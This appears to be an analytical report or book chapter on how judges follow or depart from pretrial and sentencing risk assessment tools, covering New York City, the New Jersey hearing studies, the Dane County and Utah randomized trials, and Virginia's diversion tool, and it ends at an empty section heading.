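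In violent felony cases, judges departed from recommendations of release on recognizance more often for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white defendants. The tool recommended this release for nearly equal shares of Black, Hispanic and white defendants (78, 78 and 77 percent). When it did, judges ordered the release for 26 percent of Black defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of white defendants. They set bail or ordered remand for 44, 39 and 29 percent, respectively.

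After Goh and colleagues adjusted for charges, criminal history, housing and other factors, the gap between the shares of Black and white defendants released on recognizance shrank from 17 percentage points to 9. They argue that it shrank because judges "overrate" past warrants, convictions and unstable housing, which New York's tool has already counted. A New York judge, unlike one using a COMPAS score, could avoid counting them twice because the tool's seven factors and their points are public.

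"Overrate" may be too strong a word, because the recommendation for release on recognizance covers every score from 19 to 25, and people with lower scores miss court more often. A judge who reacts to an old warrant is responding to a real difference, though it is small near the top of the scale, where 93 percent of people who score 23 or 24 attend every date. The data did not include the exact charge or anything the lawyers said, so they can't show whether racial bias or something about the allegations caused the remaining 9 points.

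Judges in different boroughs also responded very differently to the same tool. In nonviolent felony cases, they followed recommendations for release on recognizance 72 percent of the time in the Bronx, 58 percent in Brooklyn and about 40 percent in the other three boroughs. Bronx judges might seem to be the tool's most faithful users. But they were also the likeliest to depart from recommendations against release on recognizance, following only 67 percent of them in nonviolent felony cases, compared with 91 to 97 percent elsewhere. Apparently Bronx judges just release more people, whatever the tool recommends. (They were about as strict as their colleagues in violent felony cases.)

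In Queens, judges followed 50 percent of release recommendations in nonviolent felony cases in 2021 but 40 percent in 2023, using the same tool. Prosecutors' policies may explain some differences like this, since older research suggests that judges give prosecutors' bail requests considerable weight. Individual judges also vary widely. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time.

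### Two kinds of hearing in New Jersey

Researchers have to watch hearings to learn how a departure came about, because court databases cannot show this. In *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, Rengifo (2021) used a random sample of 372 hearings about pretrial monitoring in two New Jersey courts. Prosecutors asked to depart from the recommended level of monitoring in 16 percent of the hearings, and judges granted most of these requests and increased supervision. These judges may have departed from the tool's recommendation only to follow the prosecutor's.

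Rengifo also looked for signs of a reduced review, such as whether the judge told the defendant the risk scores and monitoring conditions. At least one sign appeared in 39 percent of hearings (this is not a departure rate), and older defendants and most Latino defendants tended to get the more limited review. This is a reason for caution about agreement, because a judge in such a hearing can follow a recommendation exactly without appearing to examine it.

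Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) observed 330 virtual detention hearings in a single New Jersey courtroom and found that departures from the PSA recommendation were common. Judges ordered detention or the strictest monitoring for most defendants, including some with lower risk scores. Departures were associated with signs of danger, such as the number of alleged offenses and whether the defendant was already under monitoring.

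The hearings probably explain much of the difference between the two New Jersey studies. A judge can detain someone before trial only if the prosecutor asks, according to a public brochure from New Jersey Courts. At a detention hearing, therefore, the prosecutor already wants the defendant jailed and has prepared an argument for it.

### Why the rates don't average

| Place | Tool | Hearing | Followed recommendations to release | Followed recommendations to restrict | Direction of most departures |
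|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, violent felonies | Release Assessment | Arraignment | 30% | 96% | Toward restriction |
| New York City, nonviolent felonies | Release Assessment | Arraignment | 51% | 89% | Toward restriction |
| New York City, misdemeanors | Release Assessment | Arraignment | 83% | 75% | Toward restriction |
| Southeastern county (Bechtel and colleagues) | PSA, with an officer's recommendation | Pretrial release decision | 81% | 45% | Toward release |
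| Southeastern county (Copp and colleagues) | Virginia instrument | Pretrial release decision | Under half, both kinds combined | Under half, both kinds combined | Toward restriction |
| New Jersey, two courts (Rengifo) | PSA | Monitoring hearing | – | – | Toward restriction, in most of the 16% of hearings where prosecutors asked |
| New Jersey, one courtroom (Torres and colleagues) | PSA | Detention hearing | – | – | Apparently toward restriction |

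An average of these figures would be meaningless. In the New York rows, "release" means only release on recognizance, while in the southeastern PSA county it means any release from jail. New York bars judges from considering danger to the public, but New Jersey allows it. A table or formula produced the recommendation in most rows, but an officer made it in the southeastern PSA county. A court that screens out easy cases before the hearing will have a higher departure rate than one that hears every case, even if the judges think alike.

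The table helps explain why judges' decisions, when they depart from the recommendation, are so often more restrictive, a pattern most earlier research also found. One explanation is fear of public reaction. Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large counties for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, and several dreaded releasing someone and then seeing that person on the news after a new crime. They faced no similar reaction when they jailed someone who would have caused no trouble.

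Fear can't be the whole explanation, because judges in the southeastern PSA county had the same incentives and mostly departed toward release. The direction also depends on how strict the recommendations are compared with what judges would do anyway. In New York City the tool recommended release on recognizance for 79 percent of violent felony defendants and judges ordered it for 25 percent, so departures had to run mainly toward restriction. In the southeastern county, officers recommended release for 22 percent of people and judges released 61 percent. Judges are harsher than a lenient tool and milder than severe officers. New York's misdemeanor cases fit this account: judges there departed from 25 percent of recommendations against release on recognizance and only 17 percent of recommendations for it. (Most departures still ran toward restriction, simply because the tool recommended release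 on recognizance for 92 percent of misdemeanor defendants.)

### The reasons judges give

Judges describe the tools as influential. In *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2019) surveyed judges, lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions. Bechtel and colleagues report that 80 percent of the judges said the PSA "always" or "often" informs their release decisions. Among the judges, 33 percent saw the loss of their discretion as a weakness of the tool. Esthappan reports from the same survey that 79 percent said they always or often make decisions consistent with the recommendations.

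The survey figure is much higher than the agreement rates in New York felony cases or the southeastern counties. The surveyed judges work in different courts and may be describing them accurately. But a judge who reads a low score, disagrees with it and sets cash bail can also truthfully say that the score "informed" the decision.

The judges Esthappan interviewed gave more specific reasons. They worked with four different tools in hearings that typically lasted about five minutes, and they most often reported using their own judgment when they thought a score overstated or understated the real risk. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old defendant with 0.1 gram of crack cocaine and a high score. Pretrial officers recommended maximum conditions or electronic monitoring if she released the defendant. She rejected the recommendation because the score came from a long criminal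 history, which she thought meant little in this case.

Garcia distrusted some low scores too, especially in cases involving guns with extended magazines. While Esthappan watched, Garcia ruled on six cases in thirty minutes using a standard script. In the seventh, she interrupted a public defender who was citing a low score to argue for release, and ordered detention because the defendant had used a gun with an extended magazine.

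Other judges used the charge as a general test of when to trust a score. Judge Miller advised colleagues to listen to the tool if they were going to give a recognizance bond. Otherwise, he compared it to lane markings, which a driver should mostly stay within but sometimes has to cross. A judge who takes this advice will mainly follow the tool when it recommends what the judge already planned to do. Esthappan found that many judges relied on their moral views of particular charges to decide which scores were legitimate, even though courts adopted the tools partly to reduce the role of such views.

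Lack of time pushed judges toward the score. Judge Brown said that when he sees a high score, he looks at what produced it to decide whether he agrees with the recommendation. But if he has just run into court without reading the file, he turns to the page "where there is a number". He therefore relies on the score most when he hasn't read the file he would need to check it. This is about as close as any judge in the interviews came to simply ratifying the score. Judge Williams found scores useful mainly when they were very high or very low. If she acts on that view, a middling score may have little effect on her decision, even when it comes with a definite recommendation.

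Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively, citing them to justify punitive decisions and ignoring them when they were inconvenient. The interviews support the claim that judges were selective better than the claim that they were punitive. Garcia ruled in a defendant's favor despite a high score, and another judge, Hall, admitted citing a low score to explain a release that a victim opposed. Esthappan also did not systematically compare the judges' accounts of how they decide with their rulings.

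DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, interviewed judges in three places that use the PSA. The judges said the score was in tension with their wish to learn about the defendant's life, which the PSA leaves out. This is a reasonable ground for departing from the recommendation if someone at the hearing can supply those facts. But the judges also used past crimes and violence to assess how blameworthy the defendant was. Because bail may not serve as punishment, a judge who departed for that reason would misuse their discretion, however carefully they explained the decision.

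Some judges have no reasons for departing because they don't use the score. Esthappan summarizes research by the sociologist Angèle Christin in a courtroom where judges effectively ignored risk scores because they saw them as a way to monitor judges and take the skill out of their work. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, draws on Dasha Pruss's 2023 study of judicial resistance to a recidivism tool for a more mundane explanation, that what people do with a tool depends on local habits and on how information reaches them. A judge who never receives a score will look the same as one who rejects it. Goh and colleagues say they cannot tell how often New York City's judges considered the recommendations. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found that judges were also quite divided about risk assessment at sentencing.

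### Discretion before the hearing

Another official may depart from a recommendation before the judge does. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant in jail and enters the answers into the state's tool. The tool produces a risk level, and a statewide table combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention.

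Defendants who aren't interviewed don't get a score, and some miss the interview through no fault of their own. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff falsely reported refusals to avoid arranging a meeting. A public defender told Riley that lawyers and judges then hold the missing score against defendants, as a sign that they didn't cooperate.

Officers use judgment when they answer the questions behind the score. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 and excluded odd jobs. Officers also disagreed about what counts as a history of drug abuse. Some changed their answers on purpose. When a defendant was close to the line between a recommendation for and against release, one officer would "go back and play with it" to see whether different answers about work or drugs changed the result, and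 sometimes kept the new answers if they did.

Officers can also override the result openly if they justify it to the court in writing. Under state guidelines, they should do so in no more than 15 percent of cases. But an officer can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing aggravating facts in the report. Riley heard of one place outside Virginia with no formal override policy, where the head of pretrial services had found a way to include her supervisors' own narratives in the case files.

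The officers' reasons resemble the judges'. One opposed release for homeless daily heroin users with no family or friends, because she expected them to end up back in jail or dead. Another would not recommend bond in child sex cases because of "the optics of the charge", although such defendants often have no record. An officer recommended against release in rape cases and preferred to "let the judge override me", so that nobody could blame the pretrial office if the defendant attacked someone else.

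This officer relied on the judge to decide independently, but a hurried judge may rely on the officer's judgment or the tool's result. If both happen in one case, the defendant can stay in jail even though the tool recommended release and nobody seriously considered whether that recommendation was wrong. A researcher who compares the judge's order with the officer's recommendation will record this as agreement.

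The PSA avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require an interview, but someone still has to decide which past convictions count as violent. The pretrial manager of a rural county told Riley that counties in her state computed PSA scores differently. Kentucky calculates them in state-run call centers, though officers there also write investigative reports that can influence whether a judge releases or detains the defendant.

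### Departure and influence

Judges who reject 70 percent of the recommendations for release on recognizance in violent felony cases are not following the tool automatically, but a departure can involve as little thought about the defendant as agreement does. When New York City's tool recommended release on recognizance for people facing violent felony gun charges, judges ordered something stricter 89 percent of the time. They may have examined each case and found a good reason nearly every time, but the figure looks more like the result of a rule against releasing almost anyone with a gun charge without conditions. A judge who applies such a rule replaces the tool's general policy with another, possibly better, without considering the individual defendant any more closely.

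According to Esthappan, judges who departed from a score habitually said "despite the" score and added a perfunctory moral assessment of the case. A judge could say this at the hearing after thinking hard about the score or ignoring it, so these remarks don't show how carefully the judge considered it.

A tool can also have a large effect on decisions even when judges often depart from its recommendations. In New York City's violent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance, judges ordered it more often for people with higher scores: 39 percent of those with a score of 25, 29 percent of those with 23 or 24, and 17 percent of those with 19 to 22. Judges may have responded to the scores, or they may have read the same records and reached similar conclusions on their own. Suppose that without the tool they would have released only 20 percent of this whole group on recognizance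 instead of 30 percent. The tool would then have changed the outcome for one person in ten, even though judges departed from 70 percent of its recommendations.

A high rate of agreement may not mean that the score influenced judges. In Dane County, for example, commissioners' decisions matched recommendations they never saw. To measure a score's effect, researchers have to compare decisions by judges who saw it with decisions in similar cases by judges who did not.

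## Does seeing the score change what the judge decides?

Two randomized trials, one in Dane County, Wisconsin, and one in Utah, tested whether the Public Safety Assessment changes bail decisions. In both, decisions matched the tool's recommendation about six percentage points more often when the judge saw the assessment. When judges saw it, their decisions matched the recommendation in 76 percent of cases in Dane County but only 48 percent in Utah.

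### Agreement without influence

A judge can agree with a tool without being influenced by it, because both use much the same record or because a lenient judge happens to work with a tool that makes lenient recommendations. RAND found that judges who followed recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate. Follow rates alone don't show whether the recommendations influenced some judges more than others or whether the judges who followed them most were already more lenient.

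A randomized trial can show whether seeing an assessment changes judges' decisions. Chance determines which cases come with an assessment, so two large groups of cases will be alike in other respects, and any difference in decisions beyond luck must come from the assessment. To measure the effect on how often judges agree with the tool, researchers also have to work out what it would have recommended in the cases where the judge didn't see it. The effect is the agreement rate with the assessment minus the rate without it.

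### The Dane County trial

From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk in Dane County numbered new cases in sequence. Staff calculated a PSA score for every case, but the commissioner received a printout of the score only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group because only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that they believe this was the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

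The printout contained the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. According to Danser and colleagues, the prosecutor and defense lawyer also had access to it. A changed decision could therefore come from the recommendation, the convenient summary of the record, or a lawyer's argument based on either, and the trial measured their combined effect.

Court commissioners made the Dane County decisions, although the statistical papers call the decision maker "the judge". According to a news account carried by The Good Men Project, the analysis covered hearings held by a single judge. If that is right, the figures cover only one official's decisions, and others might respond quite differently to the score.

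The interim data cover 1,891 cases from the first year, including only each person's first arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues report the counts with the framework's recommendations simplified to signature bond or cash bail.

| Commissioner's decision | Recommendation | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
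| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **All cases** | | 943 | 948 |
| **Decision matched recommendation** | | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

Without the printout, commissioners matched the recommendation in 510 + 149 = 659 of 943 cases, or 69.9 percent. With it, they matched in 543 + 173 = 716 of 948, or 75.5 percent. The difference is 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect plausibly lies between 2 and 10 points. Most of the agreement in the printout group would have existed without the tool, so the 75.5 percent figure alone could make commissioners seem to rely on it more than they did.

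Even the 69.9 percent agreement overstates how similarly commissioners and the tool assessed defendants, because two decision makers who usually choose the same option will often agree by chance. Without printouts, commissioners gave signature bonds in 75 percent of cases, and the tool would have recommended them in 64 percent. An official who ignored the files and gave signature bonds to a random 75 percent of defendants would still have matched the tool about 57 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.36).

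Commissioners went against the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without a printout and 24.5 percent with one, so the printout removed a little under a fifth of the disagreement.

### Why the average bail decision didn't move

Commissioners ordered 705 signature bonds in each group. They set 132 small and 106 large cash bonds without the printout, and 130 small and 113 large ones with it. From these totals, Imai, Jiang and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions.

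The totals stayed flat because the printout made some decisions more lenient and others harsher, and these changes roughly cancelled out. When the tool recommended a signature bond, commissioners ordered one in 85 percent of cases without the printout and 89 percent with it. When it recommended cash bail, they ordered it in 43 percent of cases without the printout and 52 percent with it. Chance could explain the first change, but probably not the second. Because Greiner and colleagues compared decisions at different levels of risk, they did find an effect, which they called statistically significant but mild: low scores made decisions more lenient and high scores made them harsher.

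Greiner and colleagues also found that bail types and amounts varied less in cases with a printout, an effect they describe as strong. This could be an improvement, since defendants with similar records should not receive very different bail because of who argued their case. But bail would also vary less if commissioners paid less attention to differences between defendants that the PSA leaves out.

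The printout may have affected men and women differently. Signature bonds went to 79 percent of women without the printout and 84 percent with it, and to 74 percent of men without it and 72 percent with it. Imai, Jiang and colleagues see signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for high-risk men, but they call this evidence only suggestive. The interim data include just 400 women.

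### Did the decisions get better?

A judge who learns something from a score should make fewer mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as mistaken if the commissioner gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble, or set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The selective labels problem seems to make the second kind of mistake impossible to count, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

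Randomization lets researchers measure the change in unnecessary cash bails without knowing how many there were. The share of people who would succeed on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each additional signature bond given to such a person therefore means one fewer unnecessary cash bail, so researchers only need to know how the number of successful signature bonds changed.

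The interim counts for new arrests show how this works. Cases that ended in a signature bond and a rearrest made up 22.4 percent of the group without printouts and 21.3 percent of the group with them. Cases that ended in a signature bond and no rearrest made up 52.4 and 53.1 percent. The first kind of mistake was thus 1.1 points rarer with printouts and the second 0.7 points rarer, or 1.7 fewer mistakes per hundred cases before rounding. That is well within what chance could produce in a trial of this size, and Ben-Michael and colleagues report no significant improvement. (They also compared commissioners with the tool acting alone, which is a separate question.)

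### The final Dane County results

The final report, which Danser and colleagues summarized in January 2024, covers the whole trial, with two years of follow-up. It again found modest changes in the direction of the recommendations. In the clearest published example, commissioners gave signature bonds to 58 percent of people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6 when they did not have the printout and 45 percent when they did. Nearly all of the difference went into bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19 to 30 percent.

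This 13-point change is more than twice the average effect on agreement in the interim data, but Danser and colleagues give it as an example, and it covers only one score. Commissioners were also nearly evenly split at such a score without the printout, so it could change many decisions.

The changes in bail had no detectable effect on later outcomes. Defendants were arrested again before their case ended in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it. There were also no statistically significant differences in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

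More people with high scores had to post cash, yet total days in jail stayed the same. One likely reason is that lower scores had the opposite effect on other defendants. Another is that the type of bail doesn't always determine whether someone stays in jail. Some people pay cash bail at once, while others remain locked up despite a signature bond because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

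Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest that outcomes were no better because the PSA sorted people by risk only weakly in the county and because bail deters only a small share of people. The second reason could explain the result almost by itself. They estimate that bail changes the behavior of one person in twenty. If the printout changed the bail decision in one case in ten, and the people whose bail changed were typical, the printout would change behavior in one case in 200, too few for a trial of this size to detect.

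For the same reason, Danser and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the system "simply had no effect" on these outcomes. The trial rules out large effects, good or bad, but not small ones. It also covers one county, where most people already received signature bonds.

### The Utah trial

In *Triage Score* (June 2026), Imai and colleagues report a second trial, which covers 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The trial again randomized whether the judge received the PSA, but kept each defendant in the same group for any later arrests. It excluded people with records from other states that the Utah software could not read.

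The judges in the Utah trial worked from an online file without a hearing, so no lawyer could use the assessment to argue for or against release, and any effect must have come from what the judge read. This makes the trial a cleaner test of a score's influence on the judge, but these judges had less information than a commissioner at a Dane County hearing.

The table gives each combination of decision and recommendation as a share of all cases in the group. Subtracting these shares from 100% gives the share of cases in which the judge chose, and the tool recommended, something stricter than release on recognizance.

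| Judge's decision | Recommendation | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | Release on recognizance | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release on recognizance | Something stricter | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Cash bail | Release on recognizance | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Cash bail | Something stricter | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| **Decision matched recommendation** | | 42.3% | 48.3% |

Agreement was far lower in Utah than in Dane County, but seeing the assessment raised it by almost the same amount, 6.0 points in Utah and 5.6 in Dane County. With nearly 10,000 cases, the Utah difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

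Agreement was low because Utah judges were much stricter than the tool. The tool recommended release on recognizance for about two-thirds of people, while judges without the PSA ordered it for 18 percent. In Dane County, the tool was stricter than the commissioners. It recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while commissioners without the printout set it in 25 percent.

Utah judges also seem to have used their own criteria to sort defendants. A judge who released a random 18 percent of defendants on recognizance would have matched the PSA's recommendations about 40 percent of the time. Judges who did not see the PSA matched its recommendations 42 percent of the time. They presumably gave most weight to factors that had little bearing on the recommendation, perhaps the charge or the officer's account of the arrest.

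A court can have low agreement with a tool and still respond to it. Among judges who saw the assessment, the agreement rate was 75.5 percent in Dane County and 48.3 percent in the other court, but the trials show that most of this gap existed before anyone looked at an assessment. Researchers who had only those two rates would mistake the gap for a much greater influence of the PSA in Dane County.

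Whether the influence was equal depends on the measure. Utah judges without the PSA disagreed with the tool in 57.7 percent of cases, so they had more room to move toward it than the Dane County commissioners did. The PSA eliminated about a tenth of those disagreements in Utah and nearly a fifth in Dane County. By this measure the Dane County commissioners were more responsive, but the difference is much smaller than the agreement rates suggest.

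The two trials differ more clearly in the direction of the effect. When the tool recommended release on recognizance, Utah judges ordered it in 20 percent of cases without the PSA and 28 percent with it. When it recommended something stricter, they followed the recommendation in about 85 percent of cases either way. The PSA therefore made decisions more lenient overall, raising the share of people released on recognizance from 18.3 to 23.6 percent. A tool evidently can't make judges much stricter if they already set cash bail for most people.

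This extra leniency did not lead to a clear increase in crime. Combining the rearrest rates Imai and colleagues give for each type of case produces a two-year rate of about 16 percent without the PSA and 17 percent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Whether the change was an improvement depends partly on values, since in their analysis the case for showing judges the PSA is stronger the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself.

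### What a net figure can hide

Seeing the assessment can bring a judge's decision into line with the recommendation in some cases and move it out of line in others. The difference in agreement rates that the trials measure is the share of cases of the first kind minus the share of the second, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Seeing an assessment could well lead a judge to depart from its recommendation. Suppose a commissioner would have set cash bail because he vaguely remembers that a defendant misses court. The printout also recommends cash bail, but it lists the missed court dates, which are all many years old, so he orders a signature bond instead. The assessment changed his decision, but because he departed from the recommendation, in the trial this counts as evidence against its influence.

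In Dane County *a* − *b* was 5.6 points. The printout may have changed 5.6 percent of decisions, all toward the recommendation, or it may have changed 15 percent toward it and 9.4 percent away. The counts show only that *a* was at most 30.1 percent, the share of cases in which commissioners disagreed with the recommendation when they had no printout. At that limit, *b* would be 24.5 percent and the printout would have changed more than half of all decisions. That is hard to believe, but 5.6 percent is still a minimum, not an estimate, of the share of defendants the printout affected.

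To count all the decisions that a score changes, researchers would have to record each judge's intended decision before the judge saw the score. Experiments outside court have done something close to this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in which participants changed their prediction about a defendant in 7 percent of cases after seeing a tool's advice. That figure includes changes in both directions, which suggests that the total share of decisions changed in court may not be far above the net effect. But the participants were only making predictions, and nobody's freedom depended on them.

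The trials could also understate the effect because the same officials decided cases with and without the assessment. After a few months, they may have learned what the tool treats as important. If they then applied its logic to cases without a printout, the two groups of decisions would become more alike and the measured effect would shrink. Imai, Jiang and colleagues assume that one case doesn't affect the decision in another, and offer some evidence for this from the trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate several judges and examine how design choices can change the effect a trial measures. Because the decisions are simulated, the results can't show how large any such error was in Dane County.

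### Reviews of the wider research

Most other research on this subject compares decisions before and after a court adopted a tool, or compares courts that use a tool with courts that don't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from research published mainly between 2010 and 2025 that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. (The best sentencing evidence comes from Virginia.)

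Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019). It found lower incarceration where courts used risk tools (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If the first effect is real, a court that jailed 50 percent of people would jail about 39 percent with a risk tool. That is not a small reduction, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both effects small. The better reason for caution is that Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias and considered the overall evidence weak.

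Dane County shows how such bias can arise. Greiner and colleagues describe a local rule that took effect ten months before the PSA arrived and required a first hearing within 48 hours for most people in custody. Around the same time, the county expanded text-message reminders of court dates and more often issued citations in place of arrests. These changes could easily reduce time in jail or missed court dates. A study that compared the county before and after 2017 might have credited the PSA with their effects. The randomized trial avoided this problem because the changes applied equally to cases with and without a printout.

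The evidence on race has similar weaknesses. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little sign that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but they said there were too few good studies.

Reviews can also confuse agreement with influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that Dane County decision makers who had the PSA followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. In the published counts, that rate is 75.5 percent. The 70 percent figure is how often commissioners matched recommendations they had not seen.

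Their claim that existing research does not suggest judges rely too much on the tools is better supported. Dane County commissioners with a printout still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, and Utah judges with the PSA did so in more than half. Departures this frequent are hard to reconcile with routine approval of bail recommendations. However, the figures cover only the choice between cash bail and release without it, not supervision levels, which in Dane County usually came straight from the framework.

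## What happened when sentencing judges in Virginia were given a risk score?

In July 2002, Virginia began recommending that judges keep certain low-risk felony defendants out of prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that the recommendation changed some sentences, but that judges followed it in only 44 percent of cases. In the version revised for a journal (2024), they report no detectable reduction in incarceration or gain in public safety.

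The judges were especially lenient toward young defendants, whom the tool rates as likely to reoffend. This leniency would look like a misjudgment of risk at a bail hearing, but a sentencing judge can agree that a 20-year-old will probably offend again and still have a good reason not to lock him up.

### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994 the Virginia legislature abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences and lengthened terms for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. The new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission built a risk tool to identify these offenders and tried it in six judicial circuits. The National Center for State Courts evaluated the program before the state expanded it and concluded in *Risk Assessment* that the tool was effective at identifying good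 candidates for diversion.

Judges in Virginia use voluntary guidelines that recommend a sentencing range, and they must give a written reason if they go outside it. Garrett and Monahan note that Virginia was the first state to add risk assessment to its guidelines so that low-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternative sentences. The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. People are ineligible if they have a past or present violent conviction, sold a large quantity of cocaine, or committed an offense with a mandatory term.

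The commission developed the score from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders, to predict who would have a new felony conviction within three years. Points were based on the type of offense, age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more earlier incarcerations as an adult. The commission set the cutoff to capture the lowest-scoring quarter of defendants and raised it by three points in 2004. A 2013 revision dropped the social and economic items from the score.

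A probation officer or prosecutor fills out the worksheets. If the score falls below the cutoff, the cover sheet has a checked box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" just under the guideline sentence. The score itself is on a later page, without a probability of reoffending. The alternative is probation or another sentence without custody. For someone facing more than 12 months in prison, it can also be a shorter term in jail.

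A recommendation for diversion widens the range of sentences that count as following the guidelines. The judge can divert the defendant or ignore the recommendation and impose the ordinary term, and doesn't have to explain either choice.

*Loomis* bars Wisconsin judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison, which is the decision Virginia's tool is meant to inform. *Punishing Risk* (2018), a law review article, calls such uses "off-label" because the creators of risk tools warn that they did not design them for choosing sentences. The term fairly describes COMPAS's use in sentencing, but not that of Virginia's tool, which the state's commission built for that purpose.

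Virginia's separate tool for sex offenses, introduced in 2001, can only recommend more punishment. It raises the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, depending on which of three cutoffs the defendant's score reaches. The judge can still sentence within the ordinary range.

Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the risk result while they negotiate. Some plea agreements fix a sentence that the judge can only accept or reject. Stevenson and Doleac's estimates therefore measure how judges and prosecutors together responded to the tool.

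### One point on either side of the cutoff

People with low scores would get lighter sentences than people with high scores even if no judge ever looked at the worksheet, because they tend to have shorter records. To separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the record, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who barely qualified for diversion with defendants who barely missed it. A single point says almost nothing about a person, so the two groups should be nearly identical except for the check in the box. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, the equation is

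sentence = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × high + *d* × (score × high) + controls,

where the score is the distance from the cutoff and "high" equals 1 for people at or above it and 0 for people below. The terms with *b* and *d* allow sentences to rise gradually with the score on each side. What remains is *c*, the sudden jump at the cutoff.

The method fails if staff adjust scores to get the result they want. This is a concern because one pretrial officer in Riley's interviews would "play with" the answers of defendants near the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac therefore checked whether age, race, gender, recent convictions, offense or guideline sentence also jumped at the cutoff, and none did. They also saw no obvious pile-up of scores just below it, but this second check is weak because the scores are so unevenly spread.

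In the tool's first two years, defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. In the *Online Appendix* to the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate the sentence gap at 1.75 months, when the average sentence was 10.7 months. The standard error is 0.8 months, so the true gap could be from a few days to more than three months.

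At the cutoff, the check mark gives the judge almost no new information about the defendant, yet it changed some sentences. In those cases judges came close to ratifying the score, but they made up only about 6% of defendants near the cutoff, and most of the others would have received the same kind of sentence with or without the mark. Judges who gave weight to the mark may also have been respecting a policy the legislature had asked for rather than deferring to a prediction.

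The tool's influence extended beyond the cutoff. After 2002, sentences rose by about 10 percent for the riskiest fifth of eligible defendants and fell by about 7 percent for the least risky fifth, both relative to the middle fifth. (Nobody had scored defendants before the tool arrived, so Stevenson and Doleac had to estimate those scores from other court data.)

### Why incarceration stayed the same

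To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed after 2002 for defendants the tool covered and for those it did not. Subtracting one change from the other removes any trend shared by both groups, such as harsher sentencing everywhere.

In the revised estimates, incarceration among covered defendants rose by 1.0 percentage point relative to the others, with a standard error of 0.8. That is consistent with no change, but not with a fall of more than about 0.7 points. The raw rates also changed little. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief, report that the share of eligible defendants whom judges diverted fell from 34 to 33 percent, and the share incarcerated rose from 81 to 82 percent.

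The tool was designed only to add leniency, yet it changed individual sentences without changing the total, probably because judges reacted to an unchecked box as well as to a checked one. Before 2002, a defendant with a middling record did not stand out from other drug defendants, but afterward the cover sheet showed that he had failed to qualify as low risk. Stevenson and Doleac infer that fewer diversions for people above the cutoff offset the extra diversions for people below it. The Dane County printouts had a similar effect on bail, with lenient and harsh changes cancelling out in the average.

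Something like the reverse happened with sex offenses. Defendants who scored just above the first cutoff got sentences about 34 percent longer than those just below it, as the legislature presumably wanted. But across all rape convictions, the incarceration rate fell by about 5 percentage points and sentence length by roughly 24 percent. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, found that sentences for sexual assault got longer. For that offense, unlike rape, the score also affected the guideline sentence. They guess that in rape cases, a low score made a lenient sentence easier to defend.

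### Why reoffending did not fall

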